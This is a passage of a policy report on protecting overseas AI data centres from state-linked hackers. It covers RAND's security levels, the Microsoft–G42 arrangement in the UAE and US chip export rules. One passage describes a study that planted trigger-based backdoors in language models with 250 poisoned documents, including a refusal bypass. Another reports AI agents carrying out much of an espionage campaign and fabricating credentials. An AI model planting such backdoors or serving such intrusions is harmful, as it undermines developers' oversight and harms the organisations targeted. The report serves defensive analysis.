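# Security of AI data centres abroad against state-linked cyber threats

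## What an AI data centre holds, who attacks it, and what counts as assurance

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses the specialised chips companies use to train large AI models and run them for customers. More and more of these sites are outside the home country of the company whose models they hold. An American cloud provider may operate the machines in a hall owned by a local firm, and a model developer on another continent may be a tenant, meaning a customer that rents computing time on the provider's machines. Both the home government (that of the provider's country) and the host government (that of the country where the site is located) then have an interest in the site.

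State-linked attackers are the hardest intruders to keep out. These groups work for a government, take direction from one, or are tolerated by one because they are useful to it. Cloud providers say they can protect their tenants from such groups. A government that licenses chip exports, or a developer about to send its best model abroad, wants some reason to believe them. The industry calls this assurance, and it can take the form of an audit or a signed measurement from a chip. Its value depends on what the data centre holds and who is attacking it.

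### The layers, from the building up

The lowest layer of an AI data centre is the physical site, which includes the land, fence, doors and loading dock, and the guards, electricians and cleaners who come and go. A provider may own the site, lease a hall from a property developer, or operate inside a building that a host-country partner owns and staffs. In the last case, the people who control access work for a different employer and live under a government that can put pressure on them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways of stealing a model. Many need no hacking, such as bribery, extortion, getting one's own candidate hired, an armed break-in or a military takeover.

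Industrial controllers run the switchgear, batteries, pumps and chillers that power and cool a data centre. The landlord or a maintenance contractor often operates these controllers, sometimes over a remote link to the manufacturer. An intruder in them is still far from having access to the models but can shut down the data hall, because AI chips run so hot that they must slow down or switch off soon after the cooling fails.

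The data centre also holds AI chips, which arrive with firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware before any operating system loads. The chip's designer writes and signs this firmware, and whoever operates the machine installs the updates. The server around the chip usually also contains a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or reinstall the machine remotely. Malicious code in the firmware or the controller can survive a complete reinstallation of all the software above it, so supply chains and repair visits matter as much as passwords. The servers usually belong to the provider, though a local partner may buy them and hire the provider to run them. On shared machines, only the hypervisor, the software that divides one server among several customers, keeps their work separate.

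Inside a data centre, a network run by the provider joins thousands of chips so that they can work on one model. The centre's links to the rest of the world may use cables owned by the host country's telephone companies.

The control plane, the layer above the network, is the software and accounts a provider uses to administer its whole cloud. Its staff may work anywhere, and an intruder who takes control of it does not need to go near the building. Intruders gained this kind of power when they stole a Microsoft signing key, which they used in 2023 to read customers' email. The top layer is the tenant's workloads: the model, the training data, the code, and the questions users ask and the answers they receive.

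Cloud contracts divide security work between the provider and the tenant, an arrangement the industry calls shared responsibility. The provider is responsible for the cloud itself, from the physical security of the building to the hypervisor and control plane, while the tenant is responsible for its own accounts, access rules, software and choice of encryption settings. The tenant's share depends on the service. A tenant that rents bare servers has to patch its own operating system, but one that only sends queries to a finished model has little to protect beyond its access keys.

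At a site abroad, this two-way split often leaves out another party, the landlord or local partner. That party has a contract with the provider but typically none with the tenant, so the tenant knows only what the provider chooses to pass on about the guards, the pumps and the repair visits. The tenant bears the loss if model weights leak through a layer it has no right to inspect.

### What there is to take or break

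Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model if they also have its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights. RAND argues for guarding weights above everything else, partly because training a model costs far more than running it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By a 2024 estimate, a thief could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A stolen copy runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, and nobody can recall it.

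The defender's one natural advantage is the size of the weights file, which already ran to terabytes for frontier models in 2024. An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network. At a limit of one megabyte a second, two terabytes would take about 23 days to get out. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about whether such caps work in practice. Some thought them extremely useful, with little loss of service, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to apply without severe harm to legitimate use.

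The methods behind a model are compact enough to leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and design know-how that make training cheaper. It notes that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Much of this knowledge is in the heads and on the laptops of the developer's researchers at home, so securing a data centre abroad protects only the part contained in the code there.

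Attackers may steal training data or poison them. Theft matters mainly for private material such as customers' records, since developers collect much of the rest from public websites. To poison the data, an attacker adds or alters documents so that the finished model misbehaves in response to a chosen trigger. Researchers used to assume that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model means an impractical amount of writing.

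Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that a model which learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model.

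A backdoor that only produces gibberish is harmless, but the same team found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. In another experiment, with a trigger that switched the model's language, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A model of 13 billion parameters is much smaller than frontier models, and nobody has shown publicly that 250 documents would be enough to poison the largest systems. The result is still worrying for an overseas site. Souly and colleagues had in mind attackers who plant pages on the public web, but someone who can write to the storage where a developer keeps its training set could place the documents directly. An egress limit would not prevent this, because the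 attacker doesn't need to move large amounts of data out of the site.

Sabotage requires even less subtlety. RAND cites NotPetya, malware that wiped its victims' machines and caused an estimated $10 billion or more in damage. A training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks is fragile, and an attacker might prefer to corrupt its results quietly than to shut it down visibly.

The last asset is computing power. Chips are scarce and expensive, and export rules keep the best ones out of some countries entirely. An intruder who can start jobs on someone else's machines uses the chips without paying and works from a network address that others are likely to trust.

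Encryption at rest and in transit protects data from anyone who steals a disk or taps a cable without the key. It does not protect model weights in use, because a chip can ordinarily compute with them only after they have been decrypted into memory, where the machine's operator, or an intruder with the operator's powers, can read them. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap with hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and isolated from the operator during processing. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the strategic next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it to be at an early stage and not yet ready for production.

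Who holds the encryption keys matters as much as whether the encryption covers data at rest, in transit or in use. If the provider stores the keys, anyone who can control its systems or compel its staff can decrypt the data.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of protection

RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It matched each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to withstand it. Many developers and governments now use the scale as shorthand.

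| Attacker class | Size of one operation | Example of an attacker | Matching level | Examples of what the level requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1 | Multifactor login; an ordinary commercial cloud |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy openings | SL2 | Guarded data centres; all keys in a key management system |
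| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A well-known criminal group, or a disgruntled employee | SL3 | Access to weights only through a restricted software interface; two independent layers of security |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | A leading state-sponsored group | SL4 | Hardware limits on output rate; confidential computing; four independent layers |
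| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that a top cyber power ranks highest | SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

The definitions are worded more weakly at the higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for anyone. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* have since set out designs, but these do not show that anyone has achieved SL5 in practice. For state-linked threats, the practical dividing line is between SL3 and SL4. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so a provider that offers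 SL3 is offering protection from criminals and insiders and should not expect it to hold against an intelligence service that has targeted the site.

The experts also disagreed about how much protection SL4 and SL5 provide, though they converged on SL1 and SL2. Views on the higher levels ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

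The scale measures resistance to the theft of weights. RAND deliberately left out data poisoning, and treated integrity and availability as important subjects for other work, so a site could meet SL4 in full and still be poorly protected against someone who wants to corrupt a training run. The analysis also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. RAND warned that where intelligence services habitually use state power on their own soil, organisations will find their weights much harder to secure than the report implies. That caveat concerned companies based in such countries, but it applies at least as strongly to a company that rents a data hall in one. The host government has police, courts and a telephone company, and might need only a court order to do what would take a foreign service a year of work.

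The table's estimates of what attackers need are also becoming outdated. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people on hacking tasks and concluded that the AI of April 2026 had made offensive capability much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. RAND's earlier study, which tested people with AI assistance, had found no statistically significant improvement. If agents can replace skilled staff, an attacker may no longer need ten professionals to achieve OC3 results, and the table's headcounts overstate the resources required.

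### What different kinds of assurance can reveal

No official ranking of assurance exists, but one can order the common kinds by how much each could reveal to an outsider.

The provider's own statement comes last. It covers what the provider knows and is willing to disclose. Writing the statement into a contract usefully adds a penalty for breaking it, but the penalty applies only once somebody discovers the breach. RAND asks only for internal reviews at SL1, the level meant to withstand amateur attackers.

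An outside audit gives stronger assurance, and RAND makes external review mandatory from SL2. The auditor takes a published list of controls, asks for documents and settings, and checks a sample. This will catch a missing log or an access review that nobody carried out. It is much worse at showing whether controls that are all in place and working correctly would stop a capable attacker, and it misses anything outside the agreed scope. The provider also usually picks and pays the auditor.

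An on-site inspector can count chips, try doors, follow a cable that appears on no plan, and talk to the night shift. But the inspector cannot tell by looking whether someone has tampered with the firmware, and the control plane may be on another continent. Abroad, the inspector also needs the host government's permission to visit, and advance notice gives everyone time to fix or hide problems.

In adversarial testing, a hired team tries to break in. At SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to designs and code. At SL4, it adds staged attempts to extract the weights. A successful attack is very strong evidence that the defences can be breached. But ten professionals working for a few months amount to an OC3 operation, so their failure is fairly weak evidence that the data centre could resist a state that can commit a hundred people for a year.

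Remote attestation is hard to rank against other forms of assurance. A chip sends a distant party a signed report identifying which hardware and software are running. For establishing that one fact, it can be better than any human check, because the tenant can demand a new report at any time, without needing permission to enter the country, and withhold its decryption keys until the report shows the expected hardware and software. But attestation cannot reveal a bribed technician, a stolen administrator's account or a leaked tenant password, and it requires trust in the chip's designer. It therefore ranks above adversarial testing for depth but below an audit for breadth.

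An inquiry after a breach can uncover the most. Investigators with access to logs and internal correspondence, ideally with legal power to demand them, can compare what the provider promised with what it did. They also see decisions that no checklist covers. But an inquiry begins only after the loss, and only if somebody noticed the intrusion and the logs still exist.

### The public record to late 2026

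Attackers can go unnoticed for a long time. The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*, a Reuters report of June 2026, describes a campaign against academic, medical and military research institutions by a group that Google calls UNC6508. The campaign ran from September 2023 to November 2025. The intruders got in through flaws in REDCap, a web application for surveys and databases, stole login details, and set up a rule that forwarded any email containing one of nearly 150 search terms to a Gmail account they controlled. Artificial intelligence was among the subjects they targeted. Google regards the methods as broadly consistent with long-standing Chinese-linked hacking. Beijing regularly denies carrying out or condoning such activity.

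Some states are also motivated by money. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes how North Korean operators used deception to get from an employee's personal device to a corporate one, then moved into the company's cloud and stole millions in cryptocurrency. In both cases the attackers got in by ordinary means, through a flaw in a web application and by deceiving an employee. Under the shared responsibility model, both weaknesses were the tenant's responsibility.

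Attackers have handed more of their work to AI since 2025. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and breached a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points, but outsiders cannot examine the records behind this estimate. The AI also made things up, at times claiming to have login details that did not work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and surveillance.

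Anthropic could see that campaign because the attackers were using its service. An attacker who runs a model privately escapes that kind of monitoring, and the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), in its edition of 8 September, appears to describe an example. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google suspects UNC6508 of installing open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, inside clouds it had broken into. The victim pays for the computing, and no AI company sees the prompts. Google's claim is only a suspicion, although Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* presents it as an observation. In a separate case in April, an attacker found an exposed access token on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and used it to start high-performance chips at the victim's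 expense.

The same edition records how fast criminal attacks have become. A group that Google believes was after money broke into one organisation's cloud, assembled an AI framework there and harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours, with no operator handling the troubleshooting. The Decoder's *Google says it stopped a mass cyberattack* reports that in May Google identified, for the first time, an attacker who used AI to find and exploit a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. SiliconANGLE notes that Google has still not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, and that one allegedly China-linked group tried to design such a tool with Google's Gemini but never got it working.

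AI firms and their models are now targets in their own right. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that state-sponsored spies and extortion gangs both sought proprietary AI research and models more often in the second quarter of 2026, at hospitals and government bodies as well as AI laboratories. Extortion gangs stole proprietary models from technology, healthcare and media companies in North America and Europe, and took drug research as well as a model from one healthcare victim.

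None of this is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state. As of December 2025 nobody had publicly documented such a theft, and the victims in Google's 2026 extortion cases remain unnamed. The nearest precedents are leaks at Meta and the French developer Mistral, where RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, cases of one of the most capable models of its time leaking irretrievably. Copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to large numbers of questions is a different offence. Google called this a form of intellectual property theft in February 2026 and tries to detect it in query traffic, since physical security at the data centre does not prevent it.

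The clean record is reassuring only to the extent that attacks become public, and the evidence on that is poor. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. UNC6508 kept reading its victims' email for about two years. A competent thief of model weights would copy the file, leave the original intact, and have good reason to keep the theft quiet.

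## Microsoft and G42 in the United Arab Emirates: security promised by contract and licence

Microsoft runs AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), in buildings that the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 constructed for it. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, so Microsoft's landlord is hard to separate from the host government. US officials worried less about the UAE than about China, with which G42 had done business for years.

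### G42's ties to China

On 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He said it also had active relationships with the telecoms manufacturer Huawei and the genomics company BGI, and that its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had held senior posts at a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati spyware maker. Gallagher asked Commerce to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List, its register of organisations that face special export restrictions.

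Gallagher feared that American technology would reach China through G42. He saw that this could happen without the hardware leaving Abu Dhabi, because Huawei might use G42's cloud. He thought products from American suppliers were at risk, including those of Microsoft, which announced its investment in G42 three months later.

By then G42 had begun to cut its Chinese ties. Its representatives described the process to four researchers who visited in October 2024 and wrote *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. G42 said that in November 2023 it had sold its passive stakes in three Chinese technology firms, including TikTok's owner ByteDance. It also said it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though one representative admitted that much of this equipment had already lost much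 of its value. Microsoft officials told the researchers that Microsoft staff had watched Huawei equipment being removed and thrown away. This is the best public evidence that G42 changed its practices, although the witnesses work for Microsoft, a G42 shareholder.

The sale of the holdings is less convincing. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. The CSIS researchers thought this looked more like a reorganisation than a true divestment. The ByteDance stake gives Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, a continuing reason to stay on good terms with Beijing, although it doesn't put Chinese equipment in a data centre.

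Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE also have an indirect link to Huawei through their main developer, Khazna. G42 owned 60 per cent of Khazna and, as of 2021, the state-owned telecoms company e& owned the other 40 per cent. In February 2024 e& signed a memorandum with Huawei on making e&'s infrastructure, including data centres, more energy-efficient. G42 could therefore remove Huawei from its own data centres while Huawei continued to work for Khazna's other owner. CSIS could not establish whether this work would involve any site run by an American company.

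### A contract with a treaty's name

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other important systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The two companies put their security promises in a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. They drafted it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, but neither government is a party to it, despite its name.

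The text of Microsoft's agreement with G42 is secret. In an account of its investments in the UAE, Microsoft (2025) says the agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers, but doesn't specify those standards.

Microsoft executives had told Reuters somewhat more in May 2024, and Free Malaysia Today carried the report as *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*. G42 would have to find out who was using Microsoft's technology and stop Chinese firms from training models with it. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could impose financial penalties, enforce them through arbitration in London, and seize G42's assets in many countries. Arbitration in London strengthens the agreement, because Microsoft would otherwise have to ask an Emirati court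 to rule against a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser.

Enforcement of the contract depends on Microsoft, because the US government didn't sign it and can't bring a claim under it. Microsoft owns part of G42, has its president on G42's board and needs the data centres. It has a strong reason to prevent a breach, since the US Commerce Department could refuse its next export licence. It has much less reason to publicise one, and arbitration is usually private.

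### The objections in Congress

The companies planned two phases. Microsoft would withhold its most sensitive technology in the first, then seek approval in the second to bring in advanced chips and perhaps model weights.

On 10 July 2024 Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, wrote to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. They complained that Microsoft's partnership with G42 was moving ahead without clear regulations or consultation with Congress. They noted that the UAE's president had recently been to Beijing, where he reportedly discussed cooperation on AI. They wanted the National Intelligence Council to assess G42's links to the Chinese state before any technology was transferred, and said that the second phase would need "significantly more robust national security guard rails".

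Neither man rejected the deal outright. *Microsoft/G42 AI Partnership EXPLAINED* (2024), from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accepts that the deal could benefit American business and relations with the UAE, but warns that technology and money might reach China's surveillance state and military research through a backdoor.

Microsoft replied that it was working closely with the US government and that national security would remain a principal priority (Alper and Bing, 2024, *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal*). G42 did not comment on the letter, but in May its executive Talal Al Kaissi had told Reuters that the company had made a "strategic commercial decision" to work with American firms and knew it would have to meet their requirements and US export rules. Emirati officials told the CSIS researchers much the same about AI, though one called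 a complete break with China "anathema".

Microsoft executives also argued to CSIS that, without their deal, Chinese companies would have supplied the UAE's AI infrastructure. They may well be right, and the argument matters for American policy as a reason to accept some risk at the site, but it does not affect how large that risk is. The chairmen wanted an independent judgement of G42 itself, which no contract between G42 and one of its investors could provide. Such intelligence assessments are usually classified, so even a reassuring one would have done little to help a tenant decide whether to trust the data centre.

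### The licences of 2024 and 2025

A source told Axios that the US Commerce Department approved the export of advanced chips to a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE in September 2024 (*Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*). Microsoft says the licences it obtained under the Biden administration let it accumulate computing power in the country equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, using a mix of A100s and the newer H100s and H200s.

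In September 2025 the Trump administration approved further licences for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. Microsoft was to use the licences for Nvidia's far more advanced GB300, adding nearly three times its existing capacity. Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) contrasted the news with President Trump's remark that such chips would not leave the United States. Smith told Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025) that Microsoft had been close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE.

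A licence gives the US government a direct power to enforce conditions that the contract does not. The Commerce Department can set the conditions, punish a company that breaks them and refuse its next application. Neither Commerce nor Microsoft has published the conditions, and both declined to comment when Axios reported some of them.

### The safeguards and what they would stop

Most of what outsiders know about the safeguards comes from Axios' unnamed sources, G42 documents shown to the CSIS researchers, and two Semafor reports, *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* and *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The UAE's ambassador in Washington added some general promises in 2025.

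| Safeguard | Threat it answers | How outsiders know | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access for people from countries under US arms embargoes (including China), or on US blacklists | A Chinese insider or visitor | Unnamed sources, to Axios | The exact wording and any exceptions |
| No model training on the chips for people from those countries | Chinese developers renting chips they cannot import | Unnamed sources, to Axios | How Microsoft detects a violation |
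| Identity checks on customers, stricter for those training frontier models | Front companies | Microsoft executives; G42 documents seen by CSIS | The checks themselves and who has failed them |
| No use for surveillance; Microsoft's permission needed before sharing with other governments or militaries | Misuse by the host government or its partners | Press reports cited by CSIS | The contract's wording |
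| Screening of staff and visitors; a separate area for the computing hardware | Theft, tampering, planted devices | Semafor | The layout and the depth of screening |
| More than 100 controls from a US government catalogue; encryption; only Western-made hardware | Remote intrusion and hidden backdoors | G42 documents seen by CSIS; Semafor | Which controls, and how G42 applies them |
| Mock attacks by US defence contractors | Weaknesses that G42 has missed | Semafor | The scope and the results |
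| Inspections, record-keeping, and notice to BIS of any non-compliance | A breach that nobody reports | G42 documents seen by CSIS | Inspectors' findings and any notices |
| "Updated and stringent" conditions in the 2025 licences | Unknown | Microsoft | Everything else |

Axios' sources said that the access rule covers people who are physically in China, which suggests that it applies to remote logins as well as physical entry. Even so, an intelligence service that wanted someone inside would recruit a person the rule allows rather than send someone with a Chinese passport. Microsoft counts almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, from 40 nationalities, and background checks can turn up debts or suspicious contacts that a list of banned countries would miss.

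The reported ban on use applies to training, but Microsoft intended these data centres mainly for inference, or running finished models for customers. The access rule may also keep Chinese customers from running models there. A front company registered in a permitted country would satisfy both rules unless the identity checks exposed it. G42 also monitors how much computing power each customer uses, partly to detect anyone training a model large enough to raise security concerns. This can work because training a large model occupies many chips for a long time. Copying a model's weights takes very little computing, so a theft would be more likely to show up in the network traffic, if at all.

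G42 told the CSIS researchers that it had voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security and privacy measures. The catalogue contains many more controls, and organisations choose from it, so the number is of little use without a list of those G42 adopted. Civilian agencies also use FIPS 140-2, the encryption standard that Semafor calls "military-level".

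The researchers toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. The controls they saw seemed consistent with normal commercial practice, but they could not fully verify G42's claims. They also noted that commercial controls are typically meant to protect privacy and prevent cybercrime, not to withstand a full-scale attack by a state. Their account is the closest to an independent inspection of the site that has been made public. The UAE government paid for travel and accommodation for some of the delegation, though not for RAND's participants, and had no say in the text.

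Semafor's report of "red teaming", or adversarial testing, by US Department of Defense contractors would be better evidence if the results were public. The contractors are private companies that do work for the Pentagon, but G42 hired them for this testing, and the Pentagon has not vouched for the site.

The known safeguards are much better suited to stopping Chinese companies from using the chips than to stopping Chinese intelligence from stealing model weights, which is understandable because Commerce was licensing chips. None of the known terms limits outbound data or requires the layered isolation that RAND recommends against leading state-sponsored groups. The secret conditions might include such measures, but a model developer would be unwise to assume they do.

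### Whether the weights are in the country

In the May 2024 interview, Smith said that model weights could not yet be encrypted while in use, and that promising methods were at least a year away. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a part of the data centre with its own walls and access restrictions for the AI chips and weights. This would reduce the number of people who could physically reach the machines, but it would not stop an intruder in the control plane.

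At that time no US regulation restricted the export of AI models, so Microsoft needed permission to export the chips but not the models, the most valuable thing it might put on them. Raimondo told the New York Times in April that the deal did not authorise the transfer of models or AI processors to G42. In July a congressional aide said that, judging from conversations with Microsoft, lawmakers expected it to export both. The two statements are compatible if Raimondo meant only the first phase, or if Microsoft moved model weights to the UAE without transferring them to G42.

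In November 2025, Microsoft wrote that it was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source providers and Microsoft itself. Because chips need a model's weights in memory to run it, this strongly suggests that the weights of at least some proprietary models have been in the country.

"Provide access" could also describe an application that runs in Abu Dhabi and sends its questions to a model elsewhere. Microsoft did not name the models or their versions, so they might have been smaller or older ones whose theft would matter less. It also did not say whether copies stay in the UAE when the models are not running, who holds the encryption keys, or whether it ever built the vault, so people outside the companies can only guess.

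### Chips for G42 itself

Until late 2025, the licences covered chips that Microsoft would operate. US officials preferred this model because some did not want to give Gulf states unfettered access to the technology, according to Middle East Eye's *Microsoft receives licence to export thousands of AI chips to UAE*. A US-UAE understanding that year envisaged 500,000 advanced chips a year for the Emirates, including 100,000 directly for G42, but at the start of November G42 was still waiting.

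Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported on 19 November that Commerce had authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. G42's allowance was larger than Microsoft's, which was the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, because one GB300 has the computing power of many A100s. Less than two years earlier, G42 had been a candidate for the Entity List.

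The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approvals depend on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but does not list the requirements. It adds that BIS will monitor compliance and "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which leaves open whether the two sides had settled the details when Commerce announced the approvals. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, has urged the department to publish the requirements.

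G42 says it will keep the chips in its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of rules and controls for American technology. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) promised that this would involve regular audits, third-party validation and active oversight by both governments. G42 lists access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and the separation of regulated systems from others, all "aligned with" US standards, which does not require anyone to certify that the standards are met. Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* describes the environment as "approved under" Commerce and BIS guidelines, a phrase that does not make clear who approved it or what examination preceded the approval.

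In February 2026 G42 announced another scheme, a "common operating picture" that would show US officials where the chips are, who controls them and what they are doing. G42 intends to verify the chips' location and use cryptography to track the work they process, down to individual tokens. Combs (2026) reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional committee the scheme was a pilot for a possible voluntary model. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* also calls it a pilot, but describes the tracking as if it already covered every workload.

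If it works, the scheme would make it much harder to move chips to China unnoticed and would give officials a record of which accounts used them, though not of who is behind each account. G42 has also made a promise to its Emirati customers that is in tension with this one. Its subsidiary Core42 offers encryption on Azure meant to stop foreign governments, including the American one, from reading customers' data even if they obtain it legally. G42 can keep both promises if US officials can see who is using the chips and how heavily, but have to rely on G42 to know what the customers are computing.

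A G42 executive told the CSIS researchers that compliance had pushed the company's costs too high and was driving customers to competitors with looser controls. He wanted Washington to standardise the requirements and apply them worldwide. His complaint suggests that the controls are expensive, but it doesn't show whether they are effective.

### What an outsider can verify

Outsiders can be confident that Microsoft made the investment and that the US Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and Humain, because the department announced the approvals itself. The figures for the size of Microsoft's own licences come from Microsoft, which, as a listed company, would take a considerable legal risk by inventing them. The UAE's ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived.

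There is far less evidence about security. At least one site looked like a competently run commercial data centre during the CSIS visit in October 2024, before the larger shipments of more powerful chips. No audit report, inspection result or list of licence conditions is public. There is also no public record of Microsoft penalising G42. This could mean that G42 kept every promise, that nobody noticed a breach, or that the two companies settled one privately.

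Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a floor plan or a list of monitoring rules would help an attacker. An attacker seems less likely to benefit from knowing which body inspects the site, how often it comes, whether it can arrive unannounced, and how many serious failings it has found. A model developer could use those facts to judge whether the inspections deserve any trust, without learning how the site is secured.

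For now, BIS is the outside body best placed to check compliance, because it can demand records from the companies and make future chip exports conditional on what those records show. Part of that leverage came from requiring companies to apply for each licence, but in July 2026 the US government exempted named companies from that requirement.

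## US export rules for overseas AI data centres, from security checklist to approved companies

Between October 2024 and November 2026 the US government tried three ways of deciding which data centres abroad could have advanced American AI chips. It first asked operators to show that their sites were secure. These security requirements were strictest in a January 2025 rule that no operator ever had to meet. In July 2026 the government named companies and agencies in the UAE that could receive the chips without a licence, and in November it turned to who uses the chips once they are running.

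### The validated end user programme

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of AI chips, normally reviews export applications one at a time. It vets some customers, called validated end users, once and then lets them receive approved goods without a licence for each shipment. For years the only validated end users were in China and India, among them Samsung's memory-chip plant in Xi'an.

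In the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), BIS opened the programme to data centres from 2 October 2024. Operators could apply for data centres in any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo. The later rules also exclude the embargoed countries, which include China and Russia. Below, "restricted countries" means the embargoed countries plus Macau.

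Applicants had to describe the guards and monitoring at each data centre, the network and the companies that serviced it, and the rules on which employees could enter the building or log in to its systems. They had to submit plans for cybersecurity, logging, staff vetting and handling incidents. They also had to list their current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it, and explain how much computing power each kind of use would need. They had to show how they would keep out Chinese equipment and suppliers.

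BIS published these questions but not the standard that applicants had to meet. It mentioned compliance with guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, without specifying a level, and left the conditions to a letter that each successful applicant would receive. An outsider could therefore read the questions without knowing which answers the government had accepted for a site.

An End-User Review Committee, which includes officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, would review applications. It would consider the applicant's record on export controls, ties to foreign companies and ability to prevent misuse of the computers. It would also consider whether the host government had assured the US government that the technology would be used safely and securely. This would have involved the host government directly, whereas the UAE is not a party to Microsoft's contract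 with G42.

Every applicant had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials, both before and after approval. An approved data centre had to report twice a year on its stock of chips, when they arrived, who received them, how it was using its computing power, and what each customer was doing with it. Officials could inspect the records behind these reports. Inspectors can find missing chips or an undeclared customer on such visits, but the rule did not provide for testing a site's security by trying to break in.

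### The security standard of January 2025

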